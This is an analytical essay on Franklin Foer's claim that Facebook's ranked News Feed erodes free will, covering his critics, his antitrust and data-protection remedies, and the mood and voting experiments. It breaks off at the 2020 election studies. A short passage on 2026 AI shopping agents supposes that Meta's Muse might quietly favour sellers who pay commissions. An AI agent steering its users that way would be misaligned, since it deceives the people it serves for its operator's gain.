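# Franklin Foer's "Facebook's war on free will" and the dispute over algorithmic manipulation

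## Foer's argument that Facebook's feed erodes free will

"Facebook's war on free will" is an essay by the American journalist Franklin Foer. The Guardian published it in September 2017 as an excerpt from his book *World Without Mind: The Existential Threat of Big Tech*, which appeared the same month. The essay discusses News Feed, Facebook's main page of posts, which software chooses and orders separately for each user. Foer argued that this ordering and Facebook's experiments on its users steer people's choices and wear down their ability to decide for themselves.

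The dispute over Foer's argument is partly about measuring how much a change in the feed alters people's moods, votes or opinions. The rest is philosophical, since people constantly influence one another and most of that influence doesn't take away anyone's freedom. Foer repeated the argument in interviews during 2017 and 2018, and reviewers quoted his book's central passages about Facebook. The account below comes from those interviews and quotations, not from the Guardian's text.

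### Foer and The New Republic

Foer edited The New Republic, a small American magazine of politics and culture, from 2006 to 2010, and left worn out from searching for an owner who would fund it. In 2012 Chris Hughes bought the magazine and brought Foer back. Hughes, then 28, had been Mark Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard and made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, described an optimistic start in which Hughes spent money on staff, consultants and good offices.

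The trouble was that Hughes wanted the magazine to earn more, which meant publishing things that a mass audience would find through Facebook, as Foer explained in Salon's *Franklin Foer's "World Without Mind" describes how algorithms erode free will* (2017). A new chief executive, who came from Yahoo, had the same idea. Foer left in December 2014 after hearing that another man was already presenting himself as the magazine's next editor and offering people jobs. Foer told Salon that he quit, but Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* reports that Hughes fired him, and a review in The American Interest says he resigned just before he would have been fired. Two-thirds of his staff also left, according to Tighe in *The Resistance*, a 2018 interview.

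In *Franklin Foer on the Existential Threat of Big Tech*, Keen asked whether the episode had coloured Foer's view of the industry, and Foer said that of course it had. He told Tighe that he was angry at the platforms, not at anyone he had worked with. The episode is some evidence, because he had watched editors change what they published to suit Facebook's software. But it is evidence about publishers, whose income depended on the feed, and the essay is mostly about readers.

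### How a ranked feed works

A Facebook user typically has more friends, pages and groups than time to read them. When the user opens News Feed, the software gathers the posts that could appear and predicts, for each one, how likely this person is to click on it, comment, share it or keep watching. It then combines the predictions into a score, which in simplified form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

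Each p is the predicted probability of one action, based on data about what the user and similar people did before. Each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values that action, which is a business decision. The ranking algorithm calculates a score for each post and puts the post with the highest score at the top.

An invented example shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a cousin's written post has a 20 per cent chance of drawing a comment from the user and a 10 per cent chance of holding the user's attention for half a minute, while a stranger's video has chances of 2 per cent and 60 per cent. With a weight of 10 on comments and 2 on attention, the cousin's post scores 2.2 and the video 1.4, so the post comes first. If the weight on attention rises to 5, the post scores 2.5 and the video 3.2, so the video comes first even though the user's tastes and friends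 have not changed.

Facebook's staff test such changes with controlled experiments, which engineers call A/B tests. Software randomly assigns users to two groups, changes one thing in the feed for only one group, and compares the groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference bigger than chance would normally produce is evidence that the change caused it. The users seldom know that they are taking part. With a million people in each group, a test can detect a difference as small as three thousandths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary), which no single user would notice. If the company keeps whichever version scores better and repeats the process thousands of times, the product drifts towards whatever raises engagement, meaning measured activity such as time spent, clicks, comments and shares, even if nobody understands why it works.

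### From Comte to the news feed

On the public radio programme On the Media in March 2018, Foer traced the ideas behind Facebook to the disorder that followed the French Revolution, when the philosopher Auguste Comte imagined societies run by engineers. Foer presents Zuckerberg as an heir to that vision. Zuckerberg talked of removing friction from life and connecting people until they understood one another, and he built a feed that uses data to work out what gives each person pleasure and what makes them anxious.

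Comte is a slightly odd ancestor, since he meant to give worldly power to bankers and industrialists and moral authority to a priesthood of sociologists. But the resemblance that interests Foer, rule by people who claim to understand society scientifically, holds. This history is evidence only of motive, because a founder can dream of governing by reason and still run a feed that barely affects anyone. Foer also thinks Zuckerberg is motivated by money. In the same interview, Foer said that the talk of reason was cover for a business that was trying to addict people to its platform.

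News Feed looks like a user's friends talking. Foer calls this a myth that Facebook keeps up, because software orders the posts to capture as much attention as possible. He accepts the claim that 60 per cent of people did not know the algorithm existed. His best example is video. He told Salon that Facebook had decided video would make money, and that clips, many of them silly, began to crowd the top of his own feed. This is the change of weights in the example above, as a user sees it. Publishers noticed it too, and Foer told Tighe that they put money into video that they would otherwise have spent on the written word.

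Foer calls Facebook paternalistic rather than simply greedy, meaning that it steers people towards what it takes to be their own good. Zuckerberg has compared the company to a government that sets policies, and Foer has in mind the policy that users should share more of their lives because the exposure will improve them. On The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #372*, he explained the reasoning with the example of a man who would not cheat if his girlfriend could find out. If people's private and public selves merged, they would behave better, and they would also forgive more because everybody's mistakes would be visible. Foer finds this creepy. He also observes, in a passage that The American Interest quotes, that the direction Facebook thinks best for its users is also the one that addicts them.

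Foer admits that Facebook's handling of fabricated news complicates this account. The company was reluctant to steer anyone, because any ruling on what counted as legitimate would have angered somebody and hurt the business. A sincere paternalist would probably not have held back. The Facebook he describes looks more like a company that improves people when doing so is profitable. On that reading, the moral language explains how Facebook justifies itself but not much of what it does.

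Foer's argument depends largely on the feed's invisibility. He grants that people need help sorting the world's news, and that newspaper editors and television programmers used to provide it. But newspaper readers knew that somebody had decided what was important. He told Salon that with Google and Facebook it is mysterious who decides and why, and that their power is greater because people are unaware of it. He called such companies "invisible gatekeepers", and he thought it hypocritical of Facebook to preach transparency to its users while hiding how its own feed works. This seems right as far as it goes, since readers who know that a newspaper leans left can allow for its bias, while users who take the feed for a plain record of what friends have been doing have no reason to.

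Foer said on The Art of Manliness that anyone who works at these companies knows they constantly test headlines, photographs and the order of posts to raise engagement. He cited Facebook's experiments in shifting users' moods and getting them to vote as proof that he was not a crank, since the company had admitted to them. Kiger (2018), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, asked whether any of this went beyond what Vance Packard had described in *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1950s exposé of the advertising industry. Foer answered that the companies can now use data to fit their influence to each individual and play on that person's anxieties, and that people who might once have turned off the television keep the phone beside them.

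Foer then concludes too quickly that the feed is addictive. A test showing that one version keeps people on the site longer does not distinguish whether they enjoyed it more or found it harder to stop. Foer's evidence that people cannot stop is largely his own struggle. He took Facebook off his phone and silenced the notifications, but some nights he still slept with the phone. He also thinks that people can learn to use these products in moderation, as most do with food and alcohol, which is surprisingly optimistic given his claim that the feed erodes their free will.

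The conclusion he draws is the sentence that interviewers kept asking him about: "algorithms are meant to erode free will".

### Three claims in one sentence

When Salon asked Foer to explain his argument, he said that algorithms create an architecture for the choices people make. The phrase echoes "choice architecture", a term from behavioural economics for how someone selects and presents the options from which another person must choose. Foer's first example was Amazon, which suggests A or B to a shopper out of everything that person might have bought. His other example was a loan. A lender would once have read the applicant's file, perhaps met the applicant, and then decided. Now somebody enters a name and a few facts, and the system returns an answer.

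Neither example comes from Facebook, and they illustrate different things. In the loan case, the lender loses a decision that was never the applicant's to make. Foer's sentence combines claims about fewer options, hidden steering and handing decisions to machines, and a reader could accept any one of these while rejecting the others.

Whether the feed leaves people with fewer options depends on what it is compared with. A user with several hundred friends would not read everything they posted, and a chronological feed would also bury most of it. The user can usually still find the buried posts on friends' pages. Foer concedes that the internet gave people much greater ability to choose what they read. Columbia Magazine reads the book as arguing that people still have choices, but that a few companies come to mediate nearly everything they do. If so, the feed mostly narrows what people notice,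 and showing how severely would require comparing ranked and unranked feeds.

Hidden steering can happen with any number of options. A user with a thousand posts to scroll through may still drift, without noticing, towards the behaviour that somebody at Facebook wanted. This claim fits News Feed best, and experiments on users can test it most directly. It also calls for a different remedy. If the problem is concealment, telling people how the feed works would fix much of it, whereas telling shoppers that Amazon chose which products to show them does not restore the ones it left out.

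People can hand decisions to machines without anything being concealed from them. In a passage that Columbia Magazine quotes, Foer writes that technology companies "hope to automate the choices, both large and small" that fill a person's day, and he told Keen that he worried about people outsourcing their mental activities to machines controlled by a few monopolies. Yet he also said on The Art of Manliness that he no longer needs to worry about his sense of direction because he has Google Maps, and he counted that among the good things. A driver who follows the map knows she is doing so and may have more routes to choose from than before, but she risks losing the ability to find her way without it. That loss would build up over years, so a week-long experiment on a news feed would be poorly suited to detecting it.

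The term "free will" overstates what is at stake here. Philosophers who write about free will are often asking about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human decisions. If determinism is true and rules out free will, then newspaper readers in 1950 had no free will either, and Facebook had none to erode. If people have free will in that sense, it is hard to see how the order of posts on a page could remove it.

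Foer uses "free will" to mean practical autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for their own reasons, which comes in degrees. When Brooke Gladstone, a host of On the Media, asked him what was at stake, he talked about society's dislike of subliminal advertising, its efforts to impose transparency, and the power to make good decisions in a democracy, which people protect because they know that others exploit their weaknesses. Distraction, ignorance and lack of practice can all reduce this capacity, and one can ask whether a feed does so without settling the metaphysics of free will.

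### The butler

Later in the same On the Media conversation, Foer said the big technology companies were in an arms race to build a personal assistant, which Zuckerberg had called a "butler", that would wake people in the morning, guide them through the day and take over the decisions that came up. He could see the appeal, since anyone would like the free time. But he feared that people would one day find they had given up all this power, were stuck in patterns of consumption they disliked, and had become stupider as a result.

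Facebook's parent company, Meta, now makes one of the most popular such products. Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), citing Zuckerberg's call with analysts, reports that a quarter of them use it daily and that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI sells a rival called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20.

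Meta and OpenAI both advertise assistants that take initiative as well as follow instructions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". This is close to what Foer had in mind, but users delegate openly. Schenck (2026) explains in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up its own plan for a task and goes ahead once the user has authorised it, while a separate agent called Sentinel checks for actions the user has not approved. It is hard to see what freedom the user loses when, in one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

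Shopping from scratch is a harder case, because the user's approval comes at the end. Someone who asks an agent to find a pair of boots may approve a purchase without ever seeing the sellers that the agent passed over, which repeats the problem of Foer's A or B. Meta will also have a stake in the outcome, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping gives the company more influence over which sellers people discover. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep users' conversations with Muse away from advertising. That promise does not by itself keep sales commissions, a separate source of income, from affecting which sellers the agent recommends. If Muse came to favour the sellers that paid Meta most, users would be steered without their knowledge inside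 a service that they had openly asked for. Neither report describes this happening. The figures support Foer's expectation that people would readily hand over such decisions, but three months is too short a time to know whether doing so has made them less intelligent.

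## How critics received the argument and Foer's remedies

Most published responses to Foer address *World Without Mind* as a whole, not the Guardian excerpt, so they discuss Amazon, Google and the decline of magazines as well as Facebook's feed. The book came out just as opinion was turning against the tech industry. Foer said on The Art of Manliness that when he began writing, people looked at him as if he were "a hippie howling into the wind", but when he was promoting the book, a radio interviewer accused him of repeating conventional wisdom. Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine, found the book capably argued "if perhaps too familiar".

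### Ambition and evidence

Tim Wu, a law professor who has written about monopolies in the information business, reviewed the book warmly in Columbia Magazine. He granted that some readers would find the thesis "a touch paranoid", since most people assume that Amazon just wants to sell them things and Facebook to show them advertising. But he argued that tools shape the people who use them, and that the tools most people rely on probably come from a few technology companies. Wu thought these companies extraordinarily ambitious, comparing them to Henry Ford at his most spiritual, and cited Google's attempt to build an intelligence greater than a human's.

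The point about tools is better than it looks. A knife shapes its user's habits, but its maker can't alter the blade every week after watching a million chefs use it. Facebook can do something like that with its feed. The point about ambition is weaker because, like the story of Comte, it is evidence only of motive. Wu was not a detached judge either. The American Interest notes that he had endorsed the book, and Foer's account of monopoly draws on Wu's *The Master Switch*.

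The American Interest's reviewer took Foer seriously but thought the harms he described were "still speculative (for the most part)", and that fabricated news and cybercrime were doing more damage. Foer does not answer this objection well enough in the book. The reviewer's comparison with fabricated news is less convincing. Foer told The Art of Manliness that Facebook had built a system propagandists could easily exploit, and if he is right, fabricated news is partly a harm caused by the feed.

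### Panic, convenience and conformity

Thierer (2018), in *Franklin Foer's Tech-Panic Manifesto*, made the libertarian case against the book for Reason magazine. He sees its fear as an old one with new targets. The sociologist Frank Furedi has traced panics about distraction back to at least 1710, and in Thierer's view each generation copes and then finds a new medium to fear. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to be slow to believe the next one, but it doesn't prove the next one false. Thierer also does not discuss Facebook's experiments on its users.

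Thierer's argument from convenience is harder to dismiss. People use the big platforms because they save effort as well as money. New parents, for example, can tell all their family and friends about the baby at once. Thierer doubts that anyone would accept higher prices or fewer options if told it was for their own good. This turns Foer's complaint about paternalism against him, and I think the objection is fair when applied to Amazon's low prices. It is a weaker defense of Facebook's feed, because Facebook combines sharing and ranking in one product, so parents who use it to share their news haven't necessarily chosen the ranking.

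Thierer also accuses Foer of contradicting himself. Foer complains that technology companies pander to their customers' tastes and then, a paragraph later, that they make everyone alike. Thierer argues that companies cannot give a diverse public all the different things it wants and also deny it any real choice.

Foer's remarks on The Art of Manliness suggest how personalized feeds can still lead everyone to read about the same subject. He said that everyone who depends on Facebook for an audience tries to latch on to whatever is already popular there, and that the result is "a new herd mentality". For example, ten magazines that once covered ten different subjects might now all write about Cecil, the lion whose killing by an American hunter filled news sites in 2015. The feed can still pick the version each reader is most likely to click, but every version is about the lion. Foer uses Cecil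 as an example himself. The Millions' *Will the Internet Destroy Us All?* (2018) quotes his line that Donald Trump "began as Cecil the Lion", meaning as a subject that drew clicks.

So pandering and conformity can go together. But Foer said in the same conversation that Facebook confirms people's biases, which should push readers apart because their biases differ. He thinks the push toward conformity is stronger "on balance" but offers no measurement. Thierer observes that many other critics complain of too many extreme views online, which seems inconsistent with conformity.

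### The old gatekeepers

Reviewers objected to Foer's nostalgia for powerful editors. Ben Tarnoff, reviewing the book for the Guardian from the left, doubted that the old gatekeepers deserved it. John Herrman of the New York Times, in a review excerpted by Book Marks, thought Foer's better era was hard to locate "anywhere outside of Foer's own memory", and noted his lack of interest in the new kinds of media that rose as his magazine declined. These objections bear on Foer's argument about free will because he judges the feed against the newspaper. If editors also narrowed what readers noticed, partly because of profit and their own prejudices, Facebook may have replaced one kind of steering with another, though Foer can still argue that readers at least knew an editor was involved.

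Paul Horwitz, a law professor and former journalist, shares Foer's nostalgia, recalling in Commonweal the thrill of buying the Sunday New York Times on a Saturday night, but he disputes the blame Foer places on Facebook. Nobody at Facebook made the Times cut copy editors or abolish its public editor, whose job was to criticise the paper, and readers, he writes, "display our preference for chaff over wheat with every click". Horwitz maintains that these are "still our choices", though he accepts that people may not fully know the forces behind them.

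This objection seems much stronger against journalists than against readers. An editor who rewrites a headline to suit Facebook has seen the traffic figures and knows what she is doing. The reader who clicks on it has seen only what the software showed him, so his click is weak evidence of what he would have preferred. Foer's claim about hidden steering is also compatible with the reader making his own choice, since it concerns how much somebody else arranged that choice.

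Horwitz also complains that Foer's alternative is hardly free either. Reading the Times, the old New Republic and an occasional well-reviewed book is, he says, "only slightly less algorithmic". (Horwitz himself had turned to Ovid, Horace and Gibbon.) He is right that a person can subscribe to a good magazine purely out of habit. That doesn't make the feed harmless, but it is a reason to ask more of readers than Foer does.

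Tarnoff's other criticism was that Foer, who sees collectivism as the problem, cannot imagine collective solutions. Foer traces this collectivism to the Californian communes of the late 1960s and sees their dream of tying everyone together in crowdsourcing and social networks. He told The Art of Manliness that technology's leaders want "Libertarianism for themselves and collectivism for everybody else". Tarnoff's criticism has some support. Herrman noted that Foer makes no case for nationalising Facebook, and another reviewer excerpted on Book Marks faulted him for paying too little attention to activism. But Foer wants laws and regulators, which are also collective solutions.

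### Breaking up the companies

Foer's case for antitrust action starts with Robert Bork, a law professor whose work in the 1960s changed how Americans thought about monopoly. In Foer's account, antitrust law was meant to protect democracy from large concentrations of private power, but after Bork the main question was whether a company kept prices low. Foer admits that Facebook passes Bork's test because it charges users nothing, but he wants to return to the older test. He said he could imagine breaking up Facebook, a stronger position than Herrman found in the book.

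Foer uses his central term, "monopoly," loosely, which is a difficulty because a court would need the technical sense. Horwitz was wary of a footnote in which Foer explains that he wants to revive the word as political rhetoric and does not mean it technically.

Critics also argue that the technology companies' dominance may not last. Thierer lists companies that once seemed unassailable, such as MySpace, Blackberry and AOL Time Warner. The American Interest's reviewer takes similar comfort from Wu's *The Master Switch*, which describes information companies that grow into giants and then become too rigid to cope with newcomers. Foer argues in his own book that today's monopolies may be "even more firmly entrenched" than their predecessors. Later events have partly contradicted him. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Meta held an illegal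 monopoly, largely because it now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

Antitrust action addresses Foer's fear of concentrated power much better than his fear for free will. TikTok and YouTube also rank their feeds, so somebody who leaves Facebook for TikTok is steered in much the same way by a different company. Competition for attention also gives companies more reason to get better at capturing it.

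Thierer reports a milder proposal from Foer, which would make the platforms public trustees with legal duties, much like federally licensed broadcasters. Foer also hints at requiring them to give equal access to many viewpoints. Thierer answers that ninety years of licensing produced limited choice and censorship, and that the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, led them to offer bland programming instead. This is his best objection to the remedies, because a rule about which opinions a feed must carry gives officials some say in its ordering, and users would be no freer if a government steered them.

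### A data protection authority

In an Atlantic article that Nextgov reprinted as *It's Time to Regulate the Internet* (2018), Foer called for an American Data Protection Authority, a name meant to echo the Environmental Protection Agency. He admired the European Union's new privacy regulation, the GDPR, which makes companies explain how they will use personal data and lets people have it erased. The American Interest quotes the version of the proposal in his book, which would let companies keep collecting data within limits and give citizens the right to purge it from the companies' servers.

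If a user erased her history under such a law, the ranking algorithm's predictions about her would become less accurate, and its steering presumably less effective. Facebook would still set the algorithm's weights, which Foer's proposal does not address.

The American Interest's reviewer expected the courts to strike down the authority under the First Amendment, and feared that any agency able to censor would eventually do so. The worry has some basis even for a limit on collecting data, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records of doctors' prescriptions, on the ground that it burdened speech. Herrman wondered whether the authority was "idealistic, plain crazy, or just impotent", and suggested that it could be all three.

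In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg came out in favour of regulation, writing in Facebook's *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* that it would be good for the internet if more countries adopted rules like the GDPR. Hazlett (2019), in *Zuckerberg's Plea*, thought this was no sacrifice, because Facebook would prosper in a less robust market. Regulation would probably have this effect because a company with billions of users can easily afford lawyers and compliance staff, and a new rival can't. If that is right, Foer's data authority would help protect the company he wants antitrust law to cut down.

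### Restraint and subscriptions

Foer also wants individuals to use their phones in moderation, read more novels and pay for journalism, so that publishers no longer have to chase traffic. In an interview with Reese (2017), *Franklin Foer wants journalism to liberate itself from Facebook*, he added that subscriptions only matter if a publication has "a strong sense of who they are", which he thought the platforms had weakened.

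The Millions' reviewer agreed about the novels but little else. She compared paywalls to bringing back horse-drawn carriages to end climate change, and thought subscriptions worked for The New Yorker and the New York Times partly because their readers were old enough to remember paying for information. She also thought Foer overrated willpower, since people can't simply go offline when their families, friends and jobs are online. Foer partly concedes this. He said on The Art of Manliness that it is almost better never to start than to start and then try to stop, but that advice does little for the two billion people who were already on Facebook.

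### A personal score

Several reviewers suspected that Foer was taking revenge on Chris Hughes, the Facebook co-founder under whom he had lost his job at The New Republic. Heller, reviewing the book for NPR, found it hard not to see "a retaliatory broadside" against Hughes and his kind, and the Dublin Review of Books (2018) called it "a very interesting book as revenge". Foer was open about his anger and said he wanted to "productively channel" it. He also said that the subject had interested him long before his own troubles. His first impetus, he said, was Amazon, which he had watched bully publishers over contracts by removing the buy button from the books of those that resisted.

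The charge of revenge doesn't refute Foer's argument, though it helps explain why so much of his evidence comes from publishing. Hughes, the supposed target, also came to share much of Foer's view. In a 2019 opinion article for The New York Times, he called for the government to break up Facebook and wrote that "we just seem to have forgotten about" the tools for checking its dominance.

### Foer on Elon Musk

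In 2025 Foer returned to the power of technology companies in an Atlantic article about NASA and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. On Fresh Air's *Has NASA ceded its mission to Elon Musk?* (2025), he said the government was so dependent on SpaceX that it could not cancel the company's contracts even when Donald Trump fell out with Musk. He mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing, saying on WNYC's *NASA's Reliance on Elon Musk* that Silicon Valley's titans often have a utopian vision of what their technology will accomplish, and that "a lot of this rests in AI".

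Much of this repeats the argument of *World Without Mind*, applied to SpaceX. In both, a founder wants to re-engineer humanity, his product is very good (Foer calls SpaceX "an incredible company"), and people come to depend on it until he can impose his vision on them. But the people who depend on Musk are officials and generals, who know what they are buying. Foer's example is that Musk restricted Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellites near Crimea during the war with Russia. Musk did that openly and even boasted about it, so the danger Foer sees here is dependence without the concealment that troubled him so much about Facebook's feed.

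Foer has also become warmer about collective effort, or at least more explicit about it. He told Fresh Air that the Apollo programme, in which 400,000 people worked together to reach the moon, was the peak of a certain American idealism. This partly answers Tarnoff. His praise is surprising because he had traced Facebook's faults to the dream of a society run by engineers, though NASA's engineers worked for an elected government.

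## What Facebook's experiments and later feed studies measured

Foer cited Facebook's experiments on users' moods and on voting as evidence that the company steers people. Researchers published the results of both, so anyone can check how large the effects were.

### The emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the mood experiment, which ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. It tested whether emotional contagion, the passing of an emotional state from one person to another, can happen through written posts alone. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University when the experiment ran.

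LIWC, software that counts emotional words, labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. By that test, 46.8 per cent of posts were positive and 22.4 per cent negative. Facebook ran two experiments at the same time, one withholding positive posts and the other negative posts. Each time a user opened News Feed, Facebook left out each post of the relevant kind with a fixed probability, between 10 and 90 per cent depending on the user. Omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages and could still appear in the feed on another visit.

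Losing posts of any kind might change how people write, so each experiment had its own control group, whose members lost the same share of posts at random. For example, if a user lost 10 per cent of positive posts, which amounted to 4.68 per cent of all posts, the matching control users lost a random 4.68 per cent of all posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups wrote at least one status update that week. The researchers compared the percentages of positive and negative words in those updates. In the table, d is the effect size, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

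| Change to the feed | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) | down 3.3% |
| Fewer negative posts | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) | down 0.3% |

A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one positive word fewer per thousand, from a starting level of a little over fifty. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the loss comes to roughly a fifth of a word per person. (The d of 0.001 looks like a misprint, since the paper's own test statistic implies about 0.01, but that is still tiny.)

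Kramer and colleagues admitted that the effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale. They calculated that in early 2013 even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is a fair point about public health, but it gives Foer little support, because free will belongs to individuals and the experiment didn't affect any individual much.

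They also argued that they had changed the feed only minimally, while everything else in a person's day affects mood. This argument is harder to accept, because a user who lost half of all positive posts would have seen the positive share of the feed drop from 47 per cent to about 31 per cent. If a cut that large barely changed what people wrote, the feed probably had only a weak influence on their emotions over a single week.

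The biggest change was in how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their controls. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and a company that wants people to keep posting would find the result about word count more useful than the one about mood. The word count result also fits Foer's description of a feed tuned for engagement better than his description of a feed that controls feelings.

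### Words and moods

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* defended the study against its angriest critics, partly on the grounds that its effects were tiny. Yarkoni compared the largest effect to a treatment that made American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. He also doubted that people's feelings had changed at all. Someone about to post about a great day at the beach may hold back out of tact after reading that an acquaintance's father has died, without feeling any sadder.

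Kramer and colleagues argued that people were not simply copying their friends' words, because users who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive ones. But tact explains that result too, since a user who hasn't just read about a death has less reason to hold back a cheerful post about a day at the beach.

John Grohol, the founder of the website Psych Central, similarly complained to BuzzFeed News that the researchers never gave anyone a mood questionnaire. He also objected that LIWC was not built for texts as short as a status update. A program that counts words will presumably mark "not happy" as positive. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the software made the same kinds of mistake in the experimental and control groups. Random errors would make a real difference harder to see but would be unlikely to create one. Grohol's first objection stands, and the study is best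 read as evidence about what people write.

Kramer also worked on a second Facebook study, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014). It used rain as a natural experiment, since rain can affect people's moods but their moods can't affect the rain. In the 100 largest American cities, a rainy day cut the number of positive posts by 1.19 per cent, and friends in cities where it was dry also became less positive. In the 2012 experiment, positive words fell by about 2 per cent of their usual level. A week of filtered posts seems to have had about as large an effect as a day of rain, though the two studies measured slightly different things.

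### Consent

Much of the public anger was about consent. Facebook had not told participants about the experiment, but according to the paper they had consented by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell's ethics board had decided the experiment fell outside its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

In July 2014 the journal that published the paper, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, editor-in-chief Verma accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research and stood by the decision to publish. But Verma was troubled that Facebook's conduct "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and a chance to opt out. Kramer apologised for the way the paper had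 described the research. Smithsonian Magazine's *Not only was Facebook's massive mood manipulation study not very nice* quotes him as saying that its benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

Yarkoni thought the anger was misplaced. He argued that Facebook had only removed emotional posts, that companies run similar experiments every day to make money, and that an outcry over the one they published would lead them to keep the rest secret. He may have been right about the last point. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the view that companies kept experimenting but stopped talking about it, though the dispute may also have encouraged Facebook to set up an ethical review process.

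Yarkoni's defence partly supports Foer, who was complaining about this sort of routine, unannounced testing. Yarkoni was "pretty sure" that most people already realised Facebook constantly shapes what they see, but Foer thought most had no idea.

### The 60 per cent figure

Foer's evidence was the claim that 60 per cent of people did not know the algorithm existed. On the Media put the figure to him, attributing it to "the best research", and he confirmed it without naming a study. The likely source is Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, who reported that 62.5 per cent of their participants were unaware of the algorithm.

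The study had 40 participants, so the figure represents 25 people. All came from the Champaign, Illinois, area, and 21 of them worked or studied at the local university. The researchers matched the group to the American population on age, sex, race and income but did not select it at random, and even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The study can show that such ignorance was common in one place, but not that 60 per cent of Facebook's users shared it.

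The researchers then showed participants the posts that the software had left out of their feeds. Those who had not known about the algorithm were surprised and angry. Participants had often assumed that posts were missing because friends had chosen to exclude them. Because the filtering was hidden, some had formed false beliefs about their friendships, a harm that counting emotional words would not detect. By the end of the study, though, most were satisfied with their feeds. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before and felt more in control.

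Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, a later and larger survey, found in 2018 that 53 per cent of adult users in the United States did not understand why the feed included some posts and not others. This suggests that Yarkoni was too confident, but it doesn't confirm the 60 per cent figure, because people can know that an algorithm exists without understanding how it chooses posts.

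### The voting experiment

The voting experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, and included every adult in the country who opened Facebook. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that Facebook put a notice at the top of News Feed for about 60 million people. The notice urged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, offered an "I Voted" button, and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 people saw the notice without the faces, and 613,096 saw no notice.

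The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the notice with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no notice, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. The notice without faces made no measurable difference, so the influence seems to have come from friends rather than from Facebook's own appeal to vote.

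Applied to 6.3 million people, 0.39 per cent gives about 25,000 votes. The records covered states with about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters, so the national estimate was about 60,000. Bond and colleagues also found that people were more likely to vote if a close friend had received the notice with faces, and they estimated that this indirect effect added another 280,000 votes. The indirect estimate is less certain because it depends on a cut-off for close friendship that they admit was arbitrary. The two estimates total 340,000 votes, or 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

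That is enough to matter in a close race. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But Facebook showed its notice to nearly everyone in the experiment. To tip an election deliberately, it would have to show the notice mainly to one side's supporters.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimated 270,000 extra votes, but the evidence was weaker than in the first experiment. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among people who received the messages and 73.91 per cent among those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant, at 0.24 percentage points, only after the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010.

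This time they also tested the notice above the feed separately from posts inside it showing that a friend had voted. The notice made recipients' close friends more likely to vote, while the posts had no detectable effect on friends. Foer's argument is about posts inside the feed. The notice was a visible request that anyone could ignore, so these experiments are rather poor evidence of hidden steering.

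### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on tests that were much smaller but lasted longer, this time with users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

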